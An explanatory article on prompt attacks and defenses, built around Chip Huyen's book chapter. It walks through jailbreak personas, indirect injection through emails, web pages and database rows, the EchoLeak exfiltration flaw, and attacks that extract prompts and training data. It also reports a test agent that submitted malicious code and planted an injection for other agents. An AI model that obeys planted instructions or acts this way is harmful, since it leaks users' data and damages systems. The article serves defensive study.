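# Chip Huyen on prompt attacks and how to defend AI applications against them

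## Huyen's book and the weakness behind prompt attacks

A prompt attack is an attempt to make an application misbehave through the text that its language model reads. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. Companies build customer-support assistants, email tools and search tools on these models. An attacker can succeed with ordinary sentences that end up where the model will read them, without breaking into a server or finding a bug in the company's code.

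Chip Huyen, a writer and computer scientist, treats defense against these attacks as part of an application developer's normal work. Huyen built machine-learning tools at NVIDIA, Snorkel AI and Netflix, founded and sold an AI infrastructure company, and taught machine-learning systems at Stanford. Huyen developed the Stanford lectures into an earlier textbook, *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022).

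In *AI Engineering*, Huyen (2024) explains how to build applications with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies can adapt. The publisher, O'Reilly, rates the 534-page book as intermediate to advanced, and Huyen says it has been the most-read book on O'Reilly's platform since its release. The fifth of its ten chapters covers prompt engineering. *Chapter 5. Prompt Engineering*, O'Reilly's preview of the chapter's opening pages, defines the term as writing an instruction that gets a model to produce the outcome the developer wants, without changing the model itself.

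"Defensive Prompt Engineering" comes near the end of that chapter, after an introduction to prompting and a set of best practices. Three of its four parts cover kinds of attack, and the fourth covers defense. Huyen explains document retrieval and agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) in chapter 6, so people who read the book in order learn about the attacks before the components that do most to make them dangerous. Guardrails, the checks that sit outside the model, have their own section in chapter 10.

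### How an application joins its text

The system prompt contains the instructions an application's developer places before the user's text. The user prompt is the text the user supplies. The context is everything the model reads for one answer: both prompts, plus any documents the application retrieved and any results its tools returned.

In a July 2024 post on the architecture of AI applications, Huyen uses the example of a customer asking how fast a certain printer prints. A printer shop's support assistant could handle this as follows.

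1. The developer has written a system prompt telling the model to be polite and to discuss only the shop's products.
2. The customer types the question.
3. The application searches the shop's files and retrieves the printer's specification sheet.
4. The application puts the system prompt, the sheet and the question together in the format the model expects, with markers showing where each piece starts.
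5. The model receives the whole as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, token by token, what should come next. The application shows the result to the customer.

The specification sheet is meant to supply a fact, but if it contained a line asking for answers in rhyme, the model might well follow it.

Something very similar has happened by accident. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his blog, Willison (2025) describes a developer who built a question-answering demo on the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When asked for the meaning of life, the demo answered as a witty gerbil. Its search step always returned the closest match, however poor, and the closest match to that question was a page of release notes. The notes included a sample command for making a model play a gerbil, and the demo's model followed it as if the user had typed it.

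SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't separate instructions from data in this way. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives both the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as tokens, and it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

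An ordinary language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to model design that rotates the embeddings of data, so that a token in data starts with a different embedding than the same token in an instruction.

The markers in step 4 have some effect. Companies train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and *AI Engineering Notes* (2025), one reader's summary of Huyen's chapter, says that models seem to enforce the system prompt more strongly than the user prompt. But that training produces only a tendency, which an attacker can work against.

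In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that markers can have little effect on which role a model assigns to a piece of text, such as the user's words or the model's own reasoning. They trained simple classifiers to detect this role from the model's internal activity, using passages that were identical apart from their markers so that the classifiers could learn from nothing else. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed its label. The researchers found similar results in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest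 to 70% where it was highest.

### Three classes of attack and the harm they do

Huyen sorts prompt attacks by what the attacker wants. *Chapter 5*, another set of study notes on the book, lists her three categories as prompt extraction, jailbreaking or prompt injection, and information extraction.

Prompt extraction means getting an application to reveal its system prompt, or working out what the prompt says. A competitor might do this to copy the product, and an attacker might do it to learn which rules to get around. Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its safety rules. Prompt injection means placing malicious instructions in the text that an application passes to its model. The instructions can be in the user's own input (direct) or in something the model reads through a tool, such as a web page or an email (indirect). Huyen puts jailbreaking and prompt injection in one class because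 both get the model to do something bad. Information extraction means getting a model to reveal its training data or private material in its context. It overlaps with prompt extraction because the system prompt is part of the context, but someone stealing a system prompt usually wants the developer's work rather than somebody's data.

Her order-status example, preserved in *AI Engineering Notes*, is a direct prompt injection. A customer asks when an order will arrive and, in the same message, adds a command to delete the order's entry from the database. The application joins the message to its system prompt as usual. The model then receives two plain-English requests from the customer and may try to carry out both.

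The result of an attack depends on what the developer has connected to the model. In the July 2024 post, Huyen distinguishes read-only actions, which fetch information, from write actions, which change something. If the assistant can only look up orders, the worst outcome is probably that it falsely says the order is gone. If it can also write to the order table, the model can request a deletion and the application can carry it out. A customer who deletes one of their own orders does little damage, but the same method would also work on other people's orders.

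The command also breaks no usual safety rule, since shops delete orders every day. The model would need information showing that this person isn't allowed to have this order deleted in this way, and the command itself doesn't include it.

Deletion of this kind is an example of the first harm listed in *Chapter 5*, the unauthorized running of code or tools. *AI Engineering Notes*, written by a reader of the book, gives a larger example, in which an attacker gets an assistant to cancel the appointments of every customer of the payments company Square. The next harm is data leaks. Huyen writes that many companies fear connecting a model to an internal database because an attacker could trick it into revealing private records.

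Help with crime includes instructions for making weapons. In March 2024 Willison had not heard of a real case in which a model helped someone commit a crime they could not have committed otherwise, and he pointed out that determined criminals have other sources. Models have become far more capable since then, so his observation is less reassuring now. As an example of misinformation, he imagined a police department hiding white text on the white background of its reports so that a journalist's model would find nothing suspicious in them, though he thought it unlikely that any department would dare. A single sentence planted in a help article could disrupt service by making a support assistant turn every customer away.

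Brand damage is the mildest of these harms and probably the easiest to cause. People try to jailbreak chatbots for fun, and Huyen remarks that the results are less amusing when the chatbot carries a company's name and logo. A brand can also suffer without an attacker. Her post mentions that the chatbot Grok suggested in an answer that OpenAI had trained it, which led people online to suspect Grok's makers of stealing OpenAI's data.

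### The dispute over "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection"

Huyen's chapter covers jailbreaking and prompt injection under a single heading, and her July 2024 post doesn't clearly separate the two terms. Under "Model jailbreaking", she discusses in one paragraph both chatbots that make controversial statements and a user who gets a system to run a database query that corrupts the company's data. Later, under "Write actions", she again describes attackers tricking a system into corrupting a database, but calls the technique prompt injection and compares it to "social engineering done on AI instead of humans".

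Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, had objected to this kind of usage four months before her post. In "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (March 2024), he defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application, which works because the application joins untrusted text to its developer's prompt. If the application does not do this, he holds, the attack is not prompt injection. He chose the name because the attack resembles SQL injection. David C now considers that comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists.

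Willison insists on distinguishing jailbreaking from prompt injection because they harm different people. A jailbreak usually results in a screenshot that embarrasses the company behind the chatbot, while prompt injection can harm a user who did nothing wrong. His standard example is a personal assistant with access to its owner's email. A stranger sends a message asking for the latest sales figures, and the assistant reads it and sends them.

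The remedies differ as well. Willison warns developers against buying a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a product might catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story but miss the request for sales figures, because forwarding figures is a normal thing to ask of an email assistant. A model's maker can train it to refuse napalm recipes to everyone, but only the application's developer can know whose instructions to forward the sales figures it should follow.

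In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff writes that a discussion on X in which Willison drew this distinction changed his mind about the two terms. Standard references still group them together, however. Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that the 2025 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, puts jailbreaking under prompt injection, as does MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, grants that the grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but says it hides differences that matter to anyone choosing tools or designing controls.

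The broad usage also avoids a hard sorting problem. Willison himself concedes that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap a good deal. Some safety rules are part of the model, while others are only sentences in a system prompt, such as many of ChatGPT's limits on image generation. A user who talks the application out of a system prompt rule has jailbroken it by prompt injection. The same message could count as one attack or the other depending on where the developer put the rule, which an outsider usually cannot see. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt.

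Willison's distinction is more useful to a developer deciding what to build. The order-status example shows why, since a filter trained on jailbreaks would not necessarily stop a request to delete an order. Huyen uses the terms more loosely, but that does not seem to have hurt her advice here. The first remedy she gives under "Model jailbreaking" is to require a person's approval for any query that inserts, deletes or updates data, which protects the database against both kinds of attack.

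## How the attacks work

### Direct attacks

Huyen covers several kinds of direct attack, according to the study notes in *Chapter 5*. Some attackers misspell a forbidden word or write it with unusual characters, so that a filter misses it but the model still understands it. Others ask for the harmful content in an unexpected form, such as a poem or a rap. *AI Engineering Notes* adds a version that hides the request inside a field of structured data. In role-play attacks, the user asks the model to speak as someone to whom the rules supposedly don't apply, such as a grandmother telling a bedtime story about napalm, or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that users gave ChatGPT. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the search for attack prompts with an algorithm that substitutes tokens, and Chao and colleagues did so with a second language model that rewrites each failed attempt.

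A direct attacker starts with only the access the application gives them. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions take effect while someone else is using the application, and they operate with that person's files and permissions.

### Indirect injection, from planted text to action

Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of indirect injection in 2023. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recounts how they used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules. Huyen describes two forms of the attack, which differ in how the text reaches the model.

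In the passive form, the attacker leaves material in a public place and waits. Huyen's example is a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attack would run roughly like this:

1. The attacker publishes a package that contains malware, with a description that makes it look useful.
2. A programmer asks a coding assistant how to do some routine job.
3. The assistant searches the web, and the attacker's page is among the results.
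4. The application copies the page into the context, next to the programmer's question.
5. The model recommends the package. If it can run commands, it may install the package itself.

The programmer may never see the attacker's page, and the attacker doesn't need to know who the programmer is.

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something similar. Willison describes a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of its exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and hid a prompt injection in the list of reported bugs, where other coding agents might read it, but the attempts failed.

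In the active form, the attacker sends the material to a chosen target. Huyen's example is an email with instructions for an assistant to forward all of the victim's mail to the attacker. The victim doesn't have to open the email, because the assistant reads the inbox.

Databases can carry instructions too. In her post on agents, Huyen counts programs that run database queries among an agent's tools, so a row from a customer table is a tool result, just as a web page is. In her example, somebody signs up under the name "Bruce Remove All Data Lee", which the application correctly stores as text. Later, an employee asks the assistant about recent customers, and the model reads the row. It may take the middle of the name for a command and write a query that deletes the data. *AI Engineering Notes* records the example with an actual database command inside the name. The plain-English version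 is more instructive because parameterised queries protect the database while the application is storing the name, but not from a harmful query that the model writes later.

Planted text can also spread from one document to another. In July 2026 Willison reported that Håkon Måløy had hidden instructions in a Word document. When somebody used that document as a source for a new one, Microsoft's Copilot could follow the instructions and copy them into the new document, from which they could spread again. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days' notice, but Willison found no fix for the whole class of attack.

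Some attacks through outside material don't need an instruction. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got the coding agent Claude Code to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it unnoticed. Willison first called this prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was something else, because the model hadn't followed a planted instruction. A filter that searches text for suspicious commands would find nothing in such a case.

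### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw that allowed an active attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025.

The attacker only had to send an employee one email and didn't need an account at the company. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a work question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to include confidential details in its answer, formatted so that the employee's software sent them to the attacker when it displayed the answer. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image. The flaw exposed the emails and files that Copilot could read on that employee's behalf.

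The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, its filter for outgoing links, and its list of approved sites from which Copilot's interface could load content. The classifier missed the email because it was worded like an ordinary business request to a person.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

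Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That overstates it somewhat, since the only known use was the researchers' own demonstration. *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot. Found in February 2024 and fixed that July, the flaw let a phishing email make Copilot collect information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link, which the user still had to click.

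### Extracting prompts and private context

An attacker who wants a system prompt can try to trick the model into repeating it. *Reverse Prompt Engineering for Fun and (no) Profit*, a December 2022 Latent Space article by Shawn Wang (swyx), describes doing this to an early version of Notion AI, a writing assistant. Within two hours he believed he had the complete prompt behind every feature. A Notion employee then commented on the forum Hacker News that some of the text was verbatim, some was reordered, some was invented, and "a bunch is missing". Wang conceded in a footnote that he had only "an educated guess".

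A model asked for its hidden instructions is likely to reply with text that looks like instructions. It may copy the real ones, paraphrase them or make some up, and the result can look equally convincing to someone who has no original to compare it with. Collections of supposedly leaked prompts, such as the rumored ChatGPT ones that *AI Engineering Notes* mentions, are therefore weak evidence of a product's real instructions.

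An attacker can also infer a prompt without asking for it. In a post on *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Willison describes output2prompt, a method that trains a separate model to guess hidden prompts from ordinary questions and answers. A filter for suspicious requests would not help, because none of these requests are suspicious. One of Wang's readers suggested comparing each answer with the system prompt and blocking close matches. Wang replied that models are good at rephrasing and that an attacker doesn't need the exact words.

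*Chapter 5* records Huyen's advice: "Write your system prompt assuming it will one day become public." Wang had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. He compared prompts to client-side JavaScript, the code a website sends to each visitor's browser. Anyone who tries hard enough can read that code, so web developers keep passwords out of it and have the server check what a visitor may do. Notion likewise protected its users by putting its AI features behind the authentication it already used for everything else.

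Comparing a system prompt to code sent to a browser is useful for thinking about secrets and permissions. A developer who puts a password in a system prompt, or relies on an instruction there to keep one customer out of another's account, is making a familiar web-security mistake. The comparison is less useful for judging whether a leaked prompt is accurate, because a browser receives the actual code, while the model may have made up part of the prompt.

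Wang went further than Huyen and argued that prompt leaks are harmless. He thought a prompt gave a company little protection from competitors, because anyone with a clear purpose and some sample outputs could write an equivalent. That seems right for the short Notion prompts he published. He also called prompt injection in general "probably" harmless, as long as the output went only to the person who had asked for it. That condition often fails now that assistants read other people's emails and act through tools.

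The rest of the context may hold more sensitive material than the system prompt. *Chapter 5* notes that private context can leak even when the developer has told the model not to share it. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, which keeps memories of past conversations. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, to stop malicious pages from making it send out data inside an address. Paul's website got around this by offering Claude a series of links and having it spell out the information through the links it chose. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links found on the pages it fetches.

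Attacks have also extracted models' private reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return some of this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, so that the customer can send it back with the next request. Willison reported in August 2026 that researchers had passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the same family, which could decrypt it, and then jailbroken the weaker model into writing it out. The attacks stopped working after the researchers informed the companies.

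Extraction attempts often fail, however. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to get a secret out of his email assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the roughly 6,000 attempts succeeded.

### What models retain from their training data

Information extraction can also target the data a company used to train its model. *AI Engineering Notes* gives three reasons for concern: a competitor could use the data to build a rival model, the text could be copyrighted, and the data could contain personal details.

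In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They used it to generate 600,000 samples of text, according to AIhub's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021), and then looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave a surprisingly high probability. One way to find them was to compare GPT-2's probabilities with those of another language model. All good models give common phrases a high probability, but if only GPT-2 gives a high probability to an odd string of names and numbers, the string was probably in its training data.

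With OpenAI's help, the researchers confirmed that 604 of the 1,800 candidates they picked this way contained text copied word for word from the training data. Under the best search settings, 67% of candidates contained copied text. One passage included a person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied text came from a single document, so a model can memorize something without seeing it on many pages.

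The 604 passages are a third of a carefully chosen sample, so they do not mean that a third of GPT-2's output was copied. By a later estimate, they make up about 0.00001% of its training data. The researchers also could not choose whose details they found.

In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) studied that last problem. They distinguished memorization, where a model can complete a passage it has seen, from association, where it can produce a person's details from their name. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They took 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from these emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because those followed an obvious pattern.

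The largest model completed 8.80% of email addresses correctly when given the 200 tokens that came before each one in the training data. When given only the person's name, it recovered 1.24% with a prompt laid out like the header of a forwarded email, and almost none with a plain request for the address. Adding the domain (the part after the @ sign) raised accuracy considerably, but a simple rule for guessing addresses generally did as well or better.

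Huang and colleagues concluded that the risk to any one person was low. An attacker who already has the text before an address can usually read the address in the same source. But their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger models generally recovered more addresses. Their result is better evidence that memorization differs from association than that today's models are safe.

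Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word endlessly could make it break off and produce unrelated text, some of it straight from its training data. Its training as a chatbot had appeared to prevent such copying, since only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote under an ordinary attack belonged to copied passages. With the repeated-word attack, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct copied passages for $200. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

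This attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published. They also found that ordinary tests would have missed the problem. ChatGPT correctly completed 3.5% of the passages it had already leaked when given their openings, while a related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75%. The chat training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it. In a follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues recovered thousands more training examples with two new attacks.

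*Chapter 5* gives a memorization rate of about 1% alongside the 2023 study. Two different measurements come out near that figure.

| What researchers measured | How they measured it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a model's output that is copied | Nasr and colleagues had nine open models write a billion tokens each, and counted tokens in exact matches of at least 50 tokens | 0.16% to 1.44% |
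| Share of the training data that a model can reproduce | Earlier researchers gave models about 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether they continued it exactly | Roughly 1% for many models |

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, reports that GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, memorized at least 1% of its training data. Neither measurement covers ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. Even 1% can be a lot of text, since GPT-J's training set is about 400 gigabytes and 1% of it would be four gigabytes.

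### Whole books

The rate can also vary widely between texts, even if it averages 1%. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues showed that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had memorized some copyrighted books so thoroughly that it could reproduce almost all of their text from a short opening.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. The researchers jailbroke those two by sending many versions of the request with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order, an automated form of disguised wording. When a model got the first lines roughly right, they kept asking it to continue, then measured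 how much of the book it had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

| Model | Altered requests before it complied | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are the best results for one very famous book. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorized heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the study can't show how much the newer ones would reproduce.

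Even so, the study makes the copyright risk look more serious than a 1% average suggests. Huyen had already warned that models can repeat passages from popular books. A model that can reproduce nearly a whole novel is a bigger legal problem, and two of the four models needed no jailbreak. In two American lawsuits, Bartz and Kadrey, judges found that training on books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence of models reproducing their work. Extraction studies could supply such evidence in later cases. A German court went further in a case against OpenAI, ruling that both a model's output and the memorized copy inside it can infringe copyright, though that ruling is under appeal.

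The book studies have less bearing on privacy. Models are much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, as passages from a famous novel probably do, whereas a private person's phone number may appear only once. Carlini and colleagues showed that text appearing only once can still be extracted, but the book experiments did not test personal details. For most application developers, the context is probably a more urgent privacy risk than the training data. EchoLeak and the attack on Claude's memory could expose current information about the person using the assistant, while Huang and colleagues could rarely extract even an email address when given a name.

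## Measuring attacks and defending through the model and the prompt

### Two error rates

A defense can fail by letting an attack through or by turning away somebody with a harmless request. Huyen measures the two failures separately, and *AI Engineering Notes* records her definitions:

- violation rate = successful attacks ÷ all attack attempts
- false refusal rate = safely answerable requests refused ÷ all safely answerable requests

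Suppose the printer shop tests its assistant with 1,000 attacks and 2,000 ordinary questions. If 40 attacks succeed, the violation rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. If the assistant refuses 60 of the ordinary questions, the false refusal rate is 60/2,000, or 3%. The notes also mistakenly call the violation rate "recall". Recall is the share of attacks that a defense catches, here 96%.

An assistant can get a violation rate of zero by refusing everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by refusing nothing, so neither rate is enough on its own. The rates also don't show how often each failure happens. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a million requests will include about 40 successful attacks and 30,000 refusals of harmless questions. The shop might still worry more about the 40 attacks, because some could do serious damage, such as deleting the order table, and the violation rate counts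 those the same as an attack that produces a rude poem.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. An attacker who keeps sending the same text to a model that always picks the most likely next token will get much the same answer each time, so later attempts add little. Targets also differ, so an average of 1% could mean that one application in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. In that case, 100 attempts on an application chosen at random still have only a 1% chance of succeeding. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than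 63%.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Huyen's defenses work at the level of the model, the prompt or the surrounding system. At the model level, a developer of models can train them to give some sources of text priority over others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, did this at OpenAI with four ranks:

| Rank | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Highest | System prompt |
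| Medium | User's messages |
| Lower | The model's own outputs |
| Lowest | Results from tools, such as web pages |

The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. If a system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. It shouldn't follow a request to sell the user a car for a dollar or explain fluid dynamics. Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to ignore requests like these, and to refuse only when it couldn't proceed otherwise.

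The researchers built different training examples for the two cases. For instructions that fit, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For instructions that don't fit, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. A model asked to translate a text thus learns to translate any command in it.

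For indirect injection, "The Instruction Hierarchy" trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it when the first model followed them. The paper treated every instruction in a tool result as one to ignore. This rule is blunt, because people often want an assistant to follow the steps on a page. For prompt extraction, the paper trained the model to refuse requests for its system prompt but to answer simple questions about it, such as whether it had a web browser.

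Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples together with ordinary training data. On all the main tests, the model with the hierarchy training resisted attacks better than a copy fine-tuned on the ordinary data alone, by "up to 63%".

The 63% figure is the improvement over the comparison model on a single test, system prompt extraction, not the share of attacks that the model blocked. It was the largest improvement in the main tests. The researchers took the attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players attack and defend prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the model revealed more than half the words of a system prompt.

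The training also helped against attacks the researchers had deliberately left out of it, including jailbreaks and password theft, with gains of up to 34%. The model handled most harmless requests nearly as well as the comparison model, but it did worse on innocent questions about its system prompt and on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected this to have little effect in normal use and thought more training data could fix it. They also expected powerful attacks to still work.

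### OpenAI's later versions

OpenAI has since split the top rank in two. Its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. "System" now means OpenAI's own instructions, and the application developer's system prompt counts as "developer", so a developer can't override OpenAI's safety rules.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the policy as a procedure. It begins with every possible response and goes through the ranks from the top. At each rank it keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless this would leave none, in which case it ignores them. If B₀ is the set of all responses and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies rank i, then:

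Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

This procedure resolves conflicts, but some injected instructions don't conflict with any others. For example, the printer's specification sheet includes an instruction to answer in rhyme. The developer wants the assistant to discuss only the shop's products, and the customer wants to know the printing speed. A rhyme about printing speed is compatible with all three instructions, so an assistant that followed the procedure literally would rhyme. The request to delete an order also conflicts with nothing unless the developer has forbidden it. OpenAI's written policy is stricter and requires models to ignore malicious instructions in tool results, but the model then has to recognize which ones are malicious.

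A ranking also helps little when the model assigns a text to the wrong source. Ye and colleagues found this confusion of roles.

Guo and colleagues also changed the training. In earlier methods, a model could rank the instructions correctly and still fail a test because the task was hard. A second model graded the answers and could make mistakes. Models could also learn to refuse anything that looked suspicious. The new training tasks are easy, such as answering only "yes" or "no", and a short program can grade them. During training, an attacker model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model and revises it based on the result. Some tasks make a harmless request look forbidden and count a refusal as a failure. In one such task, the higher-ranked instruction includes a password and states that it isn't confidential.

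The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way. In the table below, robustness is the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instructions.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behavior with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
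| Success on harmless Tensor Trust requests | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The result against human attackers is probably the most relevant to a developer, and the violation rate there was still about 12%. The model did better on most of the fixed sets of attacks. Neither of Huyen's measures would capture the drop in chat quality, because a dull or clumsy answer is not a refusal.

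Unsafe behavior fell without a matching loss of helpfulness, which matters most for borderline requests. Someone who asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid an accident, and a refusal leaves that person at risk. A better answer names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after a spill, without giving directions for making a toxic gas. OpenAI calls this kind of answer a safe completion. Under Huyen's definitions, refusing would be a false refusal, since the model could have answered safely.

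*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes more ranks, five in total, and a training method that treats violations of higher-ranked rules as more serious.

### Defending through the prompt

Most application developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can write its system prompt. The simplest defense in the prompt is an explicit prohibition, such as a rule against changing the order table. *AI Engineering Notes* suggests something like this for the customer whose name contains a database command. A prohibition adds only a few words, but the developer has to foresee the harmful action. If the rule is too broad, the assistant will also refuse customers who want to correct their address.

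A developer can also repeat the instruction after the user's text, so that it comes last before the model's answer. This is known as the sandwich defense. Repeating a 500-token instruction adds 500 tokens to every request, which costs money and can slow the answer. An agent that reads several web pages might need the instruction repeated after each one.

Developers can also warn the model about known tricks, such as users asking it to play a character who has no rules. The warning covers only tricks the developer has heard of, and it makes the prompt longer. It may also make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as a novelist asking for a villain's speech.

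Such wording helps somewhat. Wallace and colleagues tested a system prompt that listed the ranks and told the model to ignore conflicting instructions from lower ranks. Their training worked much better than this prompt, though using both sometimes gave the best results.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested written rules in an application with a database. They built a small job-advertisement site with a chatbot, using LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. LangChain put the user's question into a prompt template, the model wrote a database query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. The chatbot's database connection let it read, change or delete anything. The researchers ran each attack 30 times on GPT-3.5, both in a chatbot that could make one query per question and, where possible,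 in an agent version that could make several.

| Attack | Rules in the prompt | One-query version | Agent version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a table, change a record or copy out a table | None (default template) | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | No changes to data | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's details | Only the current user's data | 100% | 100% |
| Plant text in a job advertisement that hides the other jobs | Restricted template | 100% | 60% |
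| Plant text that changes another user's email address | Restricted template | Not possible | 100% |

The 100% success rate against the default template is weak evidence of the attacks' skill, because the template contained no rule against deleting tables and an attacker only had to ask. The results with added rules are more informative. When the researchers told the model to ignore its instructions and delete a table, it refused. When they sent a longer message with a fake record showing that the same command had already succeeded, the model complied every time. The privacy rule stopped a plain question about another user, but failed when the attacker claimed to be that user.

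The 30 runs are limited evidence because the researchers had set GPT-3.5 to choose the most likely next token almost every time, so each set of runs was close to a single test repeated. They show that a particular message worked reliably, but not how many other messages would have worked. Pedro and colleagues also reproduced almost all of the attacks on the other models that could run both versions of the chatbot (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna). The exception was the change of email address, which failed on GPT-4. All these models are now old, but the researchers' main objection to written rules still applies: they knew of no way to write a prompt that was provably safe against every possible input. The rules failed so badly here partly because nothing else limited what the chatbot could do to the database.

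Testing a defense only against attacks its designers already know can make it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defense, got past published defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Recent models under repeated attack

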